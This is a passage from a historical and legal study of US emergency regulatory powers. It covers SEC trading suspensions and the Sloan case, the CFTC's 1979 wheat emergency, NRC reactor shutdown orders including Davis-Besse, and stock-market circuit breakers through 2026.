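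Samuel Sloan owned 13 shares in the company and had traded its stock heavily, including by betting that the price would fall. He sued without a lawyer. The appeals court dismissed his first case in October 1975 after the SEC offered him a hearing. He asked for the hearing but didn't get it, so he sued again and won. The Supreme Court agreed with him in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), four and a half years after the first suspension.

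Justice Rehnquist read ten days as the longest suspension that any single set of circumstances could justify. Under the SEC's reading, it could suspend trading in a stock indefinitely without a hearing if it reconsidered the matter every ten days. In the same act, Congress had required notice and a hearing for longer measures, such as suspending a security's registration for up to a year. Rehnquist concluded that the ten days were meant to give the SEC time to prepare one of those measures or to ask a court for an injunction.

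The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence and can be used only against wrongdoers, while investors might need protection simply because they lacked information. Rehnquist replied that the SEC could publish what it knew on the tenth day and "let the investors make their own judgments". The SEC had asked a court for an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it began the first series of suspensions, so an injunction was an available alternative.

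The SEC's best argument was probably that Congress had long known of and accepted its practice. It had renewed suspensions since 1944 and told Congress so in 1963, and a Senate committee had written that it "accepts this interpretation". Rehnquist thought a few sentences in a committee report were too little to support such a sweeping power, and he cited an instruction in a 1975 report that the SEC use its longer, hearing-based remedy for extended cases. Justice Blackmun would have left the SEC some room to renew, for instance when it could not inform the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days, but he agreed that a year of suspensions without any reasoned explanation went too far.

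Justice Brennan, who also agreed with the result, thought the Court had criticized the SEC too mildly. The SEC had kept one security suspended for 13 years, and many others for most of a year. Its public notices repeated a stock phrase about the public interest and almost never gave reasons. When it finally agreed to hear Sloan, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong, though it hadn't told him what they were.

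The Court did not forbid a second suspension based on new facts, such as the discovery of another fraudulent scheme. Brennan warned that unless the SEC gave reasons each time, nobody could tell a new emergency from the old one, and the ruling would have little force.

No court can hear a case properly in ten days, and the suspension had long expired by the time *Sloan* reached the Supreme Court. Courts normally dismiss disputes that are over, but the Court decided this one because the SEC might well do the same thing to Sloan again, and each order would end before a court could rule on it. Without that exception, short halts would be very hard to challenge.

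### The futures regulator's emergency power

Congress took a different approach with futures. A futures contract fixes a price now for a commodity that the seller will deliver later. Most traders cancel out their positions before delivery. But in a corner, a trader buys contracts for more wheat than anyone can deliver, and may then be able to make the sellers pay heavily to get out of them.

In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and let it order an exchange to take any action it judged necessary to keep trading orderly "whenever it has reason to believe that an emergency exists". The statute set no time limit and defined an emergency as an actual or threatened manipulation or corner, an act of the US or a foreign government affecting a commodity, or another major disturbance that stops prices from reflecting supply and demand.

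As a further safeguard, the Senate bill required the CFTC to judge that the emergency would harm the market more than the proposed action would. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills removed this requirement because the CFTC might not be able to make that judgment at the start of an emergency. That is probably true, but a regulator that can't compare the two harms has to guess whether acting would do more harm than the emergency.

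The CFTC's chronology records an early use in November 1977, when the agency declared an emergency in a coffee contract and traders reduced their positions in an orderly way. A harder test came with the March 1979 wheat contract. By the middle of that month, with a few days of trading left, four traders held 81% of the outstanding positions. Those positions came to 9.6 million bushels, while deliverable stocks were 2.4 million. The CFTC also cited a shortage of railcars and barges to bring in more wheat and of warehouses to store it.

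The dispute lasted five days, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1979). On Thursday 15 March, the CFTC ordered the Chicago Board of Trade to suspend trading in the wheat contract on Friday. The exchange obeyed, then declared its own emergency and limited further trading to closing out existing positions or selling wheat for delivery. Its president told the CFTC that the real reason was the lost trading day. The CFTC called that reason unacceptable, so the exchange announced that "various factors" had led to its decision.

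On Friday evening the CFTC permanently ended trading in the contract and told the exchange to settle remaining positions at Thursday's price. The exchange sued on Saturday. On Sunday a district judge heard the exchange's five witnesses, who testified that there was no emergency. The CFTC offered no evidence and argued that the court had no authority to review the question. The judge blocked the order, and the appeals court refused on Monday to intervene. Trading in the contract ended on Wednesday as scheduled.

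In September the same appeals court agreed with the CFTC that judges could not second-guess its finding of an emergency, because Congress had left that finding to the CFTC's discretion. The statute let the CFTC act when it had reason to believe there was an emergency, and it did not define "manipulation" or "corner", so the judges saw no legal standard to apply. They also cited *Ewing* for the point that a power to act urgently suggests Congress did not want courts to interfere. Courts could still hear only narrow challenges, such as claims that the CFTC had acted in bad faith or violated the Constitution.

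### Was there an emergency?

Gray and Peck (1981), in *The Chicago Wheat Futures Market*, tested the CFTC's reasons against earlier years. The four traders' share looked alarming mainly because the CFTC had compared it with shares in recent years, when wheat was plentiful. Large traders normally hold a growing share as a contract nears its end, because small traders leave first. Positions had also far exceeded deliverable stocks in 1971 and 1972. In early March 1972 the ratio was almost 14 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 at the same point in 1979. Traders were also closing out the 1979 contract faster than usual.

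The price barely moved after the injunction. The contract closed at $3.77 a bushel on 15 March and $3.74 on 21 March, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent corner. Gray and Peck concluded that the evidence did not support an emergency. Their comparisons are persuasive, but the final price is weaker evidence. By then a federal regulator and a court were watching the four traders, and anyone who had planned to squeeze the market might well have abandoned the plan.

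The CFTC could have made its case at the Sunday hearing but chose not to. The hearing also weakens the argument that judges are too slow for emergencies, since the exchange had a decision before trading would have resumed on Monday.

Congress restored some judicial review when it amended the section in January 1983. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a company can challenge an emergency action in a federal appeals court, which looks at the information the CFTC had at the time. The court can't put the action on hold unless a panel of judges has held a hearing and found the action arbitrary or unlawful. A single district judge can no longer block an emergency action, as one did in March 1979.

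The CFTC's next halt was much less controversial. On Friday 4 January 1980 President Carter cancelled sales of 17 million tonnes of grain and soybeans to the Soviet Union in response to its invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981). On Sunday the CFTC suspended futures trading in wheat, corn, oats, soybean meal and soybean oil for two days. It didn't have to predict a manipulation, because an act of the US government affecting a commodity was by definition an emergency. The halt gave traders time to absorb the news, and the CFTC set an end date from the start, though the statute didn't require one.

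That March, as silver prices collapsed, the CFTC voted against suspending silver futures. It did not use its emergency power for decades afterward, as the law firm Reed Smith notes in *A review of the CFTC's emergency powers*. Officials told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that they regard the power as a last resort and prefer to ask traders to act voluntarily. In the summer of 1989 they asked the Italian group Ferruzzi at least ten times to reduce a very large soybean position, according to the GAO's *Chicago Futures Market* (1990). Ferruzzi refused, and the exchange, rather than the CFTC, eventually issued the emergency order.

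### A strict trigger or a short limit

Drug law limits the emergency power mainly at the point when it is invoked. The secretary must personally find that a drug poses an imminent hazard, and the suspension can then last as long as the proceedings do. This protects companies from careless orders, but it also makes secretaries hesitate. Nine months passed between the advisory committee's unanimous vote on phenformin and Califano's order. If the Bureau's estimates were right and use was steady, the drug killed between 36 and 540 people in that time.

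Congress could let the SEC suspend trading on little more than an opinion because the ten-day limit reduces the damage from a mistake. But the limit did little for Canadian Javelin's shareholders until a court enforced it. The CFTC, by contrast, can act under a fairly broad definition of an emergency and for as long as it thinks necessary.

A short limit also works only if the problem can be addressed before the limit expires. That is often possible in a stock market, because the SEC can publish what it has learned and traders can adjust their prices. But phenformin would have been just as dangerous after ten days, and the FDA needed 18 months to finish the ordinary proceedings. A ten-day limit would have put the drug back on sale unless the secretary could renew the suspension repeatedly, as the SEC had been doing with Canadian Javelin.

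## 1979 to 2002: nuclear shutdown orders, and one that was not issued

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a reactor on a less strict finding than drug law requires, and its shutdown orders are not subject to the ten-day limit that the Supreme Court enforced against the SEC in *Sloan*. It also has its own inspectors at the plants. In 1979 and 1987 it closed reactors that had not had an accident. In autumn 2001 its staff drafted another shutdown order, but the agency decided not to issue it.

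### What the Atomic Energy Act allows

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a reactor to operate only after it finds that the finished plant matches its application and will operate within the law and the agency's rules. The Atomic Energy Commission made these findings until 1975, when the NRC took over its regulatory work.

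The NRC can modify or revoke a licence. The grounds for revocation include false statements in the application, breaches of the licence, and any condition that would have justified refusing it. Under the last ground, even an owner who has done nothing wrong can lose a licence if engineers discover that the approved design is unsafe. The act's section on hearings also covers suspensions, and it entitles anyone whose interests are affected to a hearing on request.

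The act requires revocations to follow the ordinary procedure in 5 U.S.C. 558(c), with its two exceptions. In cases of "extreme importance" to national defence or public health and safety, the NRC may also take back a plant's nuclear material, or enter the plant and operate it, before any hearing. It must pay the owner just compensation for using the plant, but these sections do not provide compensation to an owner who only has to shut down.

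### From the order to the hearing

The NRC's regulation on orders is 10 CFR 2.202. Under the current version, in eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, a shutdown works as follows:

1. The NRC serves an order that states the violations or "potentially hazardous conditions" and the action it proposes.
2. The order can take effect at once if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was wilful. The NRC has to state its reasons.
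3. The licence holder normally has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing. Other people whom the order harms can ask for one too.
4. The licence holder can also ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to set aside the immediate effect of the order. The NRC staff must respond within five days.
5. The presiding officer cannot grant a stay in the meantime. If the officer decides against the staff, that decision goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act.

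At the fourth step, the licence holder must first produce evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The staff then has to persuade the officer only that it had "adequate evidence" for the order and for making it immediate. It doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. The licence holder has no right to subpoena witnesses or demand the staff's documents for this purpose. The NRC set out these burdens in a rule in the Federal Register (2015).

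Safety Light, a Pennsylvania company with licences for radioactive materials, tried this route. On 10 December 2004 the NRC staff suspended two of its licences, partly because the company had missed monthly payments into a fund for cleaning up its site. On 24 January, in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), a panel of three judges refused to set aside the suspension's immediate effect. The suspension applied throughout the 45 days that the challenge took.

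The NRC added this kind of challenge in the early 1990s, so the owners whose reactors it shut down in 1979 and 1987 could not use it. They could ask for a hearing, but their reactors had to stay shut while they waited.

### Five reactors and an error in addition

The NRC gets its evidence largely from plant owners, who must report certain defects promptly, and from inspectors who visit the plants. In 1978 it also began stationing resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time.

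In October 1978 the Duquesne Light Company reported that an earthquake might overstress some pipes at its Beaver Valley reactor in Pennsylvania. Engineers had been rechecking the pipes because some valves had turned out heavier than the design assumed. Duquesne first blamed errors in hand calculations, then withdrew that explanation. On 6 December it reported that it had fixed the problem. It also mentioned that an old computer program and a newer one used different methods to combine the forces on the pipes, but did not explain the difference.

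An NRC inspector repeatedly phoned the plant for more information, then questioned Stone and Webster, the engineering firm that had designed it. In January 1979 the inspector's regional office asked headquarters to investigate. Two weeks later the NRC's inspection staff had still not formally handed the question to its reactor specialists. Stone and Webster would not send its proprietary computer results, so it had to bring them to a meeting on 8 March.

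The cause emerged at that meeting. The old program calculated the loads that an earthquake's sideways and vertical motions would each put on a pipe. These loads could be positive or negative, depending on their direction, and the program simply added them.

Suppose that the horizontal motion produces a load of +10 and the vertical motion a load of −8 (these figures are invented). The old program would calculate a total of 2, which could make a heavily loaded pipe look almost unloaded. Engineers can't rely on the two loads to cancel out, because they may not peak at the same moment. Adding their sizes gives 18. Newer programs took the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives √(10² + 8²), or about 13.

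Beaver Valley stopped generating power the next day. NRC staff spent 10 to 12 March checking designs at Stone and Webster's offices. On 13 March Harold Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, ordered Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee, FitzPatrick in New York and the two Surry reactors in Virginia to shut down. The NRC had taken more than four months to understand the problem and five days to act on it. It later wrote that it was "troubled by the length of time" the discovery had taken.

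Denton (1979) based the orders for Surry on Stone and Webster's statement that it had used the same version of the program there as at Beaver Valley. He did not identify any pipe at Surry that was too weak, but reasoned that an earthquake might damage several safety systems at once, including the backups. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, and Surry 2, already closed for repairs, had to stay closed. Before restarting the reactors, the owner had to recalculate the loads on all affected safety systems with a correct program and repair any parts that did not meet the engineering code.

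The other four reactors stayed closed for between ten weeks and just over five months. The costs below are those of replacement power, less the nuclear fuel saved, from NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*:

| Reactor | End of the halt, 1979 | Length | Net cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 24 May | 10 weeks | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | August | about 21 weeks | $160,000 |
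| FitzPatrick | 14 August | 22 weeks | $330,000 |
| Surry 1 | 22 August | 23 weeks | $340,000 |

If those daily costs held throughout, the total was about $160 million. Denton had estimated that each site had a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an earthquake stronger than the one its reactor was designed for. Over five months, the chance was between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 24,000. The NRC warned that such estimates could vary by more than a factor of ten, and a weaker earthquake might also have damaged pipes that the program had wrongly passed.

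The recalculations found real but limited defects. Beaver Valley needed six pipe supports modified, three shock absorbers added and at least one connection reinforced. About 95% of the stresses and loads there would have stayed within permitted limits in an earthquake of the strength the plant was designed for. The rest might have exceeded them in an earthquake less than half as strong, although exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily break a pipe. At Maine Yankee, the NRC had expected the error to be extensive, but it affected only 19 lines.

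By October the NRC had found the same error in calculations for about 20 other operating reactors, but it did not order any of them to close. In most cases the faulty method had been applied to only a few systems, and the reactors generally kept running while their owners recalculated. The NRC had thus aimed its 13 March orders at the reactors where it thought the error was widespread, although it was wrong about one of them.

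### The other reactors of Three Mile Island's design

On 28 March 1979, fifteen days after those orders, a reactor designed by Babcock and Wilcox, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, suffered a partial meltdown. The NRC staff concluded that the company's reactors were unusually sensitive to interruptions in the supply of water to their steam generators, which held relatively little water. The reactors also had no automatic shutdown triggered directly by a loss of that supply.

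The NRC did not immediately close the other reactors of this design. It first sent their owners instructions for avoiding the errors that operators had made at Three Mile Island. Senator Hart asked why it had treated a real accident less urgently than a hypothetical earthquake. The NRC replied that one earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the equipment meant to contain it. A repeat of Three Mile Island would require several things to go wrong in a particular order, and the NRC thought that was unlikely in the next few weeks because operators now knew what to watch for.

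This distinction is reasonable, but the NRC soon changed its mind about how long it could wait. After its staff reviewed the design in late April, the owners agreed to shut down the reactors. Crystal River 3 in Florida shut down on 23 April and Rancho Seco in California on 28 April, as Denton recorded in a letter to its owner. Between 7 and 17 May the NRC issued orders covering seven operating units, according to NRC (1979), a letter to a member of Congress.

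NRC's *Order* for Crystal River turned what the owner had already promised into a legal duty. The reactor could restart once the owner had done five things:

1. made the emergency supply of water to the steam generators faster and more reliable
2. written procedures for running that supply without the main control system
3. installed an automatic reactor shutdown for when the main water supply or the turbine failed
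4. analysed small leaks and told operators how to respond to them
5. trained every licensed operator on a simulation of the accident.

Denton's office had to confirm that the work was satisfactory. Requesting a hearing would not suspend the order. The owner could make longer-term improvements after the restart. The NRC cleared the last of the seven units on 6 July, about two months after the first order.

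Unit 1 at Three Mile Island stayed closed for more than six years, although the accident had not damaged it. It had been shut for refuelling at the time. On 2 July 1979 the NRC ordered it to remain shut until after a public hearing on the equipment, emergency planning and the company's competence to run a reactor.

New allegations kept prolonging the case. In 1981 the NRC staff reported that two senior operators might have cheated in their licensing exams, and the hearing board reopened the evidence. A separate investigation into whether staff at Unit 2 had falsified records of leaks before the accident led to a criminal conviction of the company. Thirteen parties took part in more than 155 days of hearings.

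To prevent this kind of delay, the commissioners had planned to separate the decision on lifting the order from the appeals, and expected to make it before any appeal was complete. But by the time they voted to allow a restart, in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the appeals were complete on all but two issues. They acknowledged, citing court rulings about airlines, that the law obliged them to lift an immediately effective order once the concerns behind it had been resolved.

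A federal appeals court kept the plant closed for several more months, then refused, by 10 votes to 2, to hear the remaining objections (Los Angeles Times, *Power Plant Restart OKd*). Operators started the reactor on 3 October 1985.

Some of the delay at Unit 1 was justified, because the NRC had good reason to doubt the company's honesty. But Unit 1 also stayed shut longer than Crystal River because its restart conditions were harder to verify. An official could check whether Crystal River had a new automatic shutdown, but it was harder to show that a company had become trustworthy, and each new allegation reopened the question.

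### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

The NRC faced the same difficulty at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania with two working reactors. On 24 March 1987 it received a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Its investigators confirmed enough of the report for the NRC to order a shutdown on 31 March, according to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. Unit 3 had 36 hours to shut down, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), and Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

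The NRC issued the order because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, although no equipment had failed. In the order, it called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". An NRC official testified that the shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC proposed the $1.25 million fine for the company in 1988. It also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

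The company had to write a recovery plan and reduce its maintenance backlog. The NRC reviewed the plan, inspected the plant several times and held public meetings. The NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after such a shutdown, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review of the case. In March 1989 the NRC limited operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 24 hours in any 48-hour period. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 that April to lift the order, two years after it took effect, but the company still had to complete a technical checklist before reaching full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989).

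### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is another Babcock and Wilcox reactor. Control rods enter the reactor through metal tubes, called nozzles, in the steel lid of its pressure vessel. In early 2001 the owner of Oconee, a South Carolina plant with the same design, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, pressure could force the nozzle out and the reactor would lose cooling water.

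That August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down by 31 December. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown date of 16 February, according to NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power.

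The reactor shut down on 16 February, and the inspection found cracked nozzles. On 7 March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the corrosion the most serious safety issue in the US nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

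Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, investigated why the agency had not issued the order. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, he reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy. He also concluded that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. It should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance of safety, the ground it had used at Peach Bottom.

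Meserve (2003), writing for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, accepted that one of the five findings was "correct in part" and called the rest "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He described the delay as slight.

GAO reviewed the decision and found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it used its guidance on changing a licence. The agency did not always follow that guidance and generally did not record how it had applied it. GAO also found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

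NRC (2004) replied that GAO's draft lacked balance and did not acknowledge how heavily the NRC must rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information. This defence has some merit, because in 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 while arguing for the later date, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter listing the actions it expected, including getting the agency's approval before restarting Davis-Besse, according to a separate letter from the NRC's inspection team (NRC 2002). Under the NRC's existing procedure for long shutdowns, a special panel oversaw the repairs and judged whether the plant was ready (NRC, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*). The plant did not restart until March 2004.

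### Why the NRC acted in 1979 and waited in 2001

The evidence against Davis-Besse in autumn 2001 was arguably at least as good as the evidence against Surry in March 1979. In both cases the NRC had found a defect at one plant and had reason to expect it at another. Denton decided that Surry should stay closed until its owner had done the calculations, but the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running until its owner had done the inspection.

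The law probably did not prevent the staff from issuing an immediately effective order. They would have had a good chance of defending one, because cracks in the same kind of nozzle at a reactor of the same design are more than "mere suspicion". But FirstEnergy had offered to shut the reactor down only six weeks later than the staff wanted. Accepting that date avoided a contested hearing, and an official could easily believe that little would happen in six weeks. In 1979 the owners could not offer the NRC a similar compromise, because they did not yet know how long the recalculations would take.

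The cost of a shutdown also seems to have mattered more in 2001 than in 1979. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press report published in the Fort Myers News-Press after the March 1979 orders, noted that the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions. If Bell was right, staff considered them anyway at Davis-Besse. Such a rule can't stop officials from thinking about cost, and it may discourage them from recording that they did. Califano's third test for phenformin, by contrast, required him to consider openly what the halt would do to patients.

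It would be unfair to blame the delay for the cavity, because the acid had been corroding the metal for years. An order in December would have revealed the damage only about six weeks earlier. The NRC staff were worried about cracks and did not expect corrosion on this scale. GAO's criticisms are stronger because they don't depend on the cavity. The NRC could have known in 2001 that its own risk estimate was above its usual limit.

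The NRC also learned less from its access to the plants than one might expect. GAO found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion at Davis-Besse but had not recognised their importance or fully reported them. The NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good operator, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors on site, but the NRC needed a tip to discover that most of the operators had been sleeping or neglecting their duties. The Beaver Valley inspector did better by refusing to accept a report that the problem was fixed, but would have had nothing to pursue if the company had not reported a problem.

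## 1987 to 2023: automatic trading halts and emergency orders in financial crises

The NRC had months to decide about Davis-Besse, and its staff could discuss a shutdown without making the reactor more dangerous. Stock market officials may have only minutes, and traders who hear that officials are considering a halt may rush to sell first. After the crash of 1987, US exchanges began to write trading halts into their rules so that nobody has to decide during a crash.

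### Why the exchanges decided in advance

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Some of the selling came from "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which large investors followed computer models and sold stock index futures as prices fell. The SEC regulated the stock market in New York and the CFTC regulated the index futures market in Chicago, so neither agency could stop both. The SEC also needed the president's approval to close the stock exchanges.

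Around midday the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, told reporters that he might at some point talk to the New York Stock Exchange about a very brief trading halt. The news reached traders soon after 1 p.m., and the SEC then had to deny planning one. We can't tell how much selling his remark caused, but anyone who feared they couldn't sell later had a good reason to sell at once.

In January 1988, a presidential commission under Nicholas Brady reported on the 1987 crash. Parts of the market had in effect halted during the crash because there were too few buyers and the trading systems could not cope. The commission preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and their advisers. Economists also compare a crash to a bank run, in that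 investors who would rather hold their shares sell because they expect others to sell first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard tool against such runs, but also as poorly understood.

The first circuit breakers, which the SEC approved in October 1988, halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were falls of 12% and 19% at the time. Share prices then rose so much that by July 1996 the same thresholds meant falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the new thresholds were still too low.

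On 27 October 1997 the circuit breakers halted trading for the first time, at 2:36 p.m., with the Dow down 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, but by 3:30 the index had reached the second threshold and the market closed for the day, down about 7%. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had been running out of buyers, and counted 11 earlier days since 1945 on which the Dow had fallen as far, in percentage terms, as the first threshold. In 1998 the exchanges switched the thresholds from points to percentages. Automatic halts avoid delays caused by officials hesitating, but someone still has to keep the thresholds up to date.

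### The thresholds today

The 1998 circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow fell 10%, 20% or 30%. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., just short of the first threshold, so the circuit breakers never triggered. Some shares briefly traded for a penny before the index rebounded within minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, measured on the broader S&P 500 index. It made them permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

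Each day's thresholds depend on the previous day's close. Suppose the index closes at 7,385.00, the level displayed with Ehsan (2026), in *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week*. The next day's halts would be:

| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,868.05 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,424.95 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 5,908.00 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

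If the index fell to the 7% level, 6,868.05, at 11:00 a.m., trading would stop until 11:15. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so the next halt would come if the index reached the 13% level, 6,424.95.

Because the thresholds reset daily, a slow crash may never trigger a halt. Three consecutive daily falls of 6% would take almost 17% off the index without reaching a threshold. In November 2026, a sell-off led by AI companies took the S&P 500 down 3.7% (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*), about half the fall required for a halt.

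The flash crash also led to limits on individual stocks. Under the first version, in June 2010, a move of 10% within five minutes paused trading in a stock, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced it, blocking trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a stock averaging $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the best offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, or the best bid stays at $105 for that long, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

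These pauses are much more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020 they affected more than 28% of stocks listed on the two main US exchanges, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

### March 2020

The 7% circuit breaker operated four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread. The Working Group's report gives the times to the second:

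| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the index's stocks had completed their opening auctions. The halt mechanism worked well on all four days. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, although the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts began. All the stocks in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

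Whether the halts calmed the market is less clear. The MWCB Working Group thought they did, because prices were less volatile afterwards. The SEC called this evidence inconclusive, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, leaving almost no earlier trading that day for comparison, and because prices normally become steadier after the first part of the day anyway. The SEC agreed that the halts had apparently done no harm, and made the rule permanent on that basis.

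### Whether a coming halt speeds up selling

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders sell faster as the market approaches the threshold for a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors know that during a halt they couldn't adjust their holdings as news arrived. This makes shares riskier to own, so some investors sell before the market reaches the threshold. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell.

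A test of the model used data on S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold for a trading halt at each moment. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading increased, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises.

The pattern fits the model, but frightened investors make a market volatile whether or not it has a circuit breaker. There is also little evidence from close to the 7% threshold. In its 2021 report, the Working Group counted only five days since the introduction of Limit Up-Limit Down on which the S&P 500 had fallen by at least 6%, all of them in March 2020.

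The Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index kept falling after each 7% halt and so had not settled at the threshold. This argument is weak because the theory concerns what happens before a halt. Research by WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, provides more direct evidence. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts.

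China's experience in January 2016 is the strongest case against badly designed halts. Its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and closing for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first day of the scheme, the index passed both thresholds. On 7 January it reached the 5% threshold about 15 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, the market closed for the day within about two minutes. The regulator abandoned the scheme that evening, after four days.

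The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt could expect very little time to sell before the second. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and added to volatility rather than stabilising the market.

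Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, recommends wider thresholds for markets that are normally more volatile, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. He would also look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone, and saw no obvious signs of it in March 2020. South Korea might be a market that needs wider thresholds. On 6 November 2026 its exchange halted trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That many halts means either that 2026 was an extraordinary year or that 8% is too tight for that market.

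### The SEC's powers under section 12(k)

Circuit breakers deal only with falling prices. For everything else the SEC has section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, which includes the ten-day suspension at issue in *Sloan*. The current text in the U.S. Code gives it three powers:

| Power | Trigger | Time limit | President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | The SEC's opinion that investors and the public interest require it | 10 business days | None |
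| Suspend all trading | The same | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he does not disapprove, and can end the suspension |
| Issue an emergency order that changes, suspends or adds rules | An "emergency" | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days in total if the SEC finds that the emergency continues | Can end the order |

The second power used to require the president's approval. Congress relaxed this slightly in 1990, but the SEC still cannot act without a response from the White House. It must also consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC before closing the markets, unless the emergency makes that impracticable.

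Congress also added the third power in 1990. It covers almost any matter the SEC regulates and does not require public comment first. The SEC first used it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly to relax a rule so that companies could buy back more of their own shares when trading resumed.

At that time, emergency orders could last no more than ten business days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) and a 2003 report of the same name describe bills that would have allowed 30 business days, and in some circumstances 90 calendar days. The law that passed in 2004 set the limit at 30 calendar days. It also widened the definition of an emergency, which had covered sudden, excessive price movements and breakdowns in settling trades, or a substantial threat of either. The law added any major disturbance that substantially disrupts the markets or the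 processing of trades, or threatens to.

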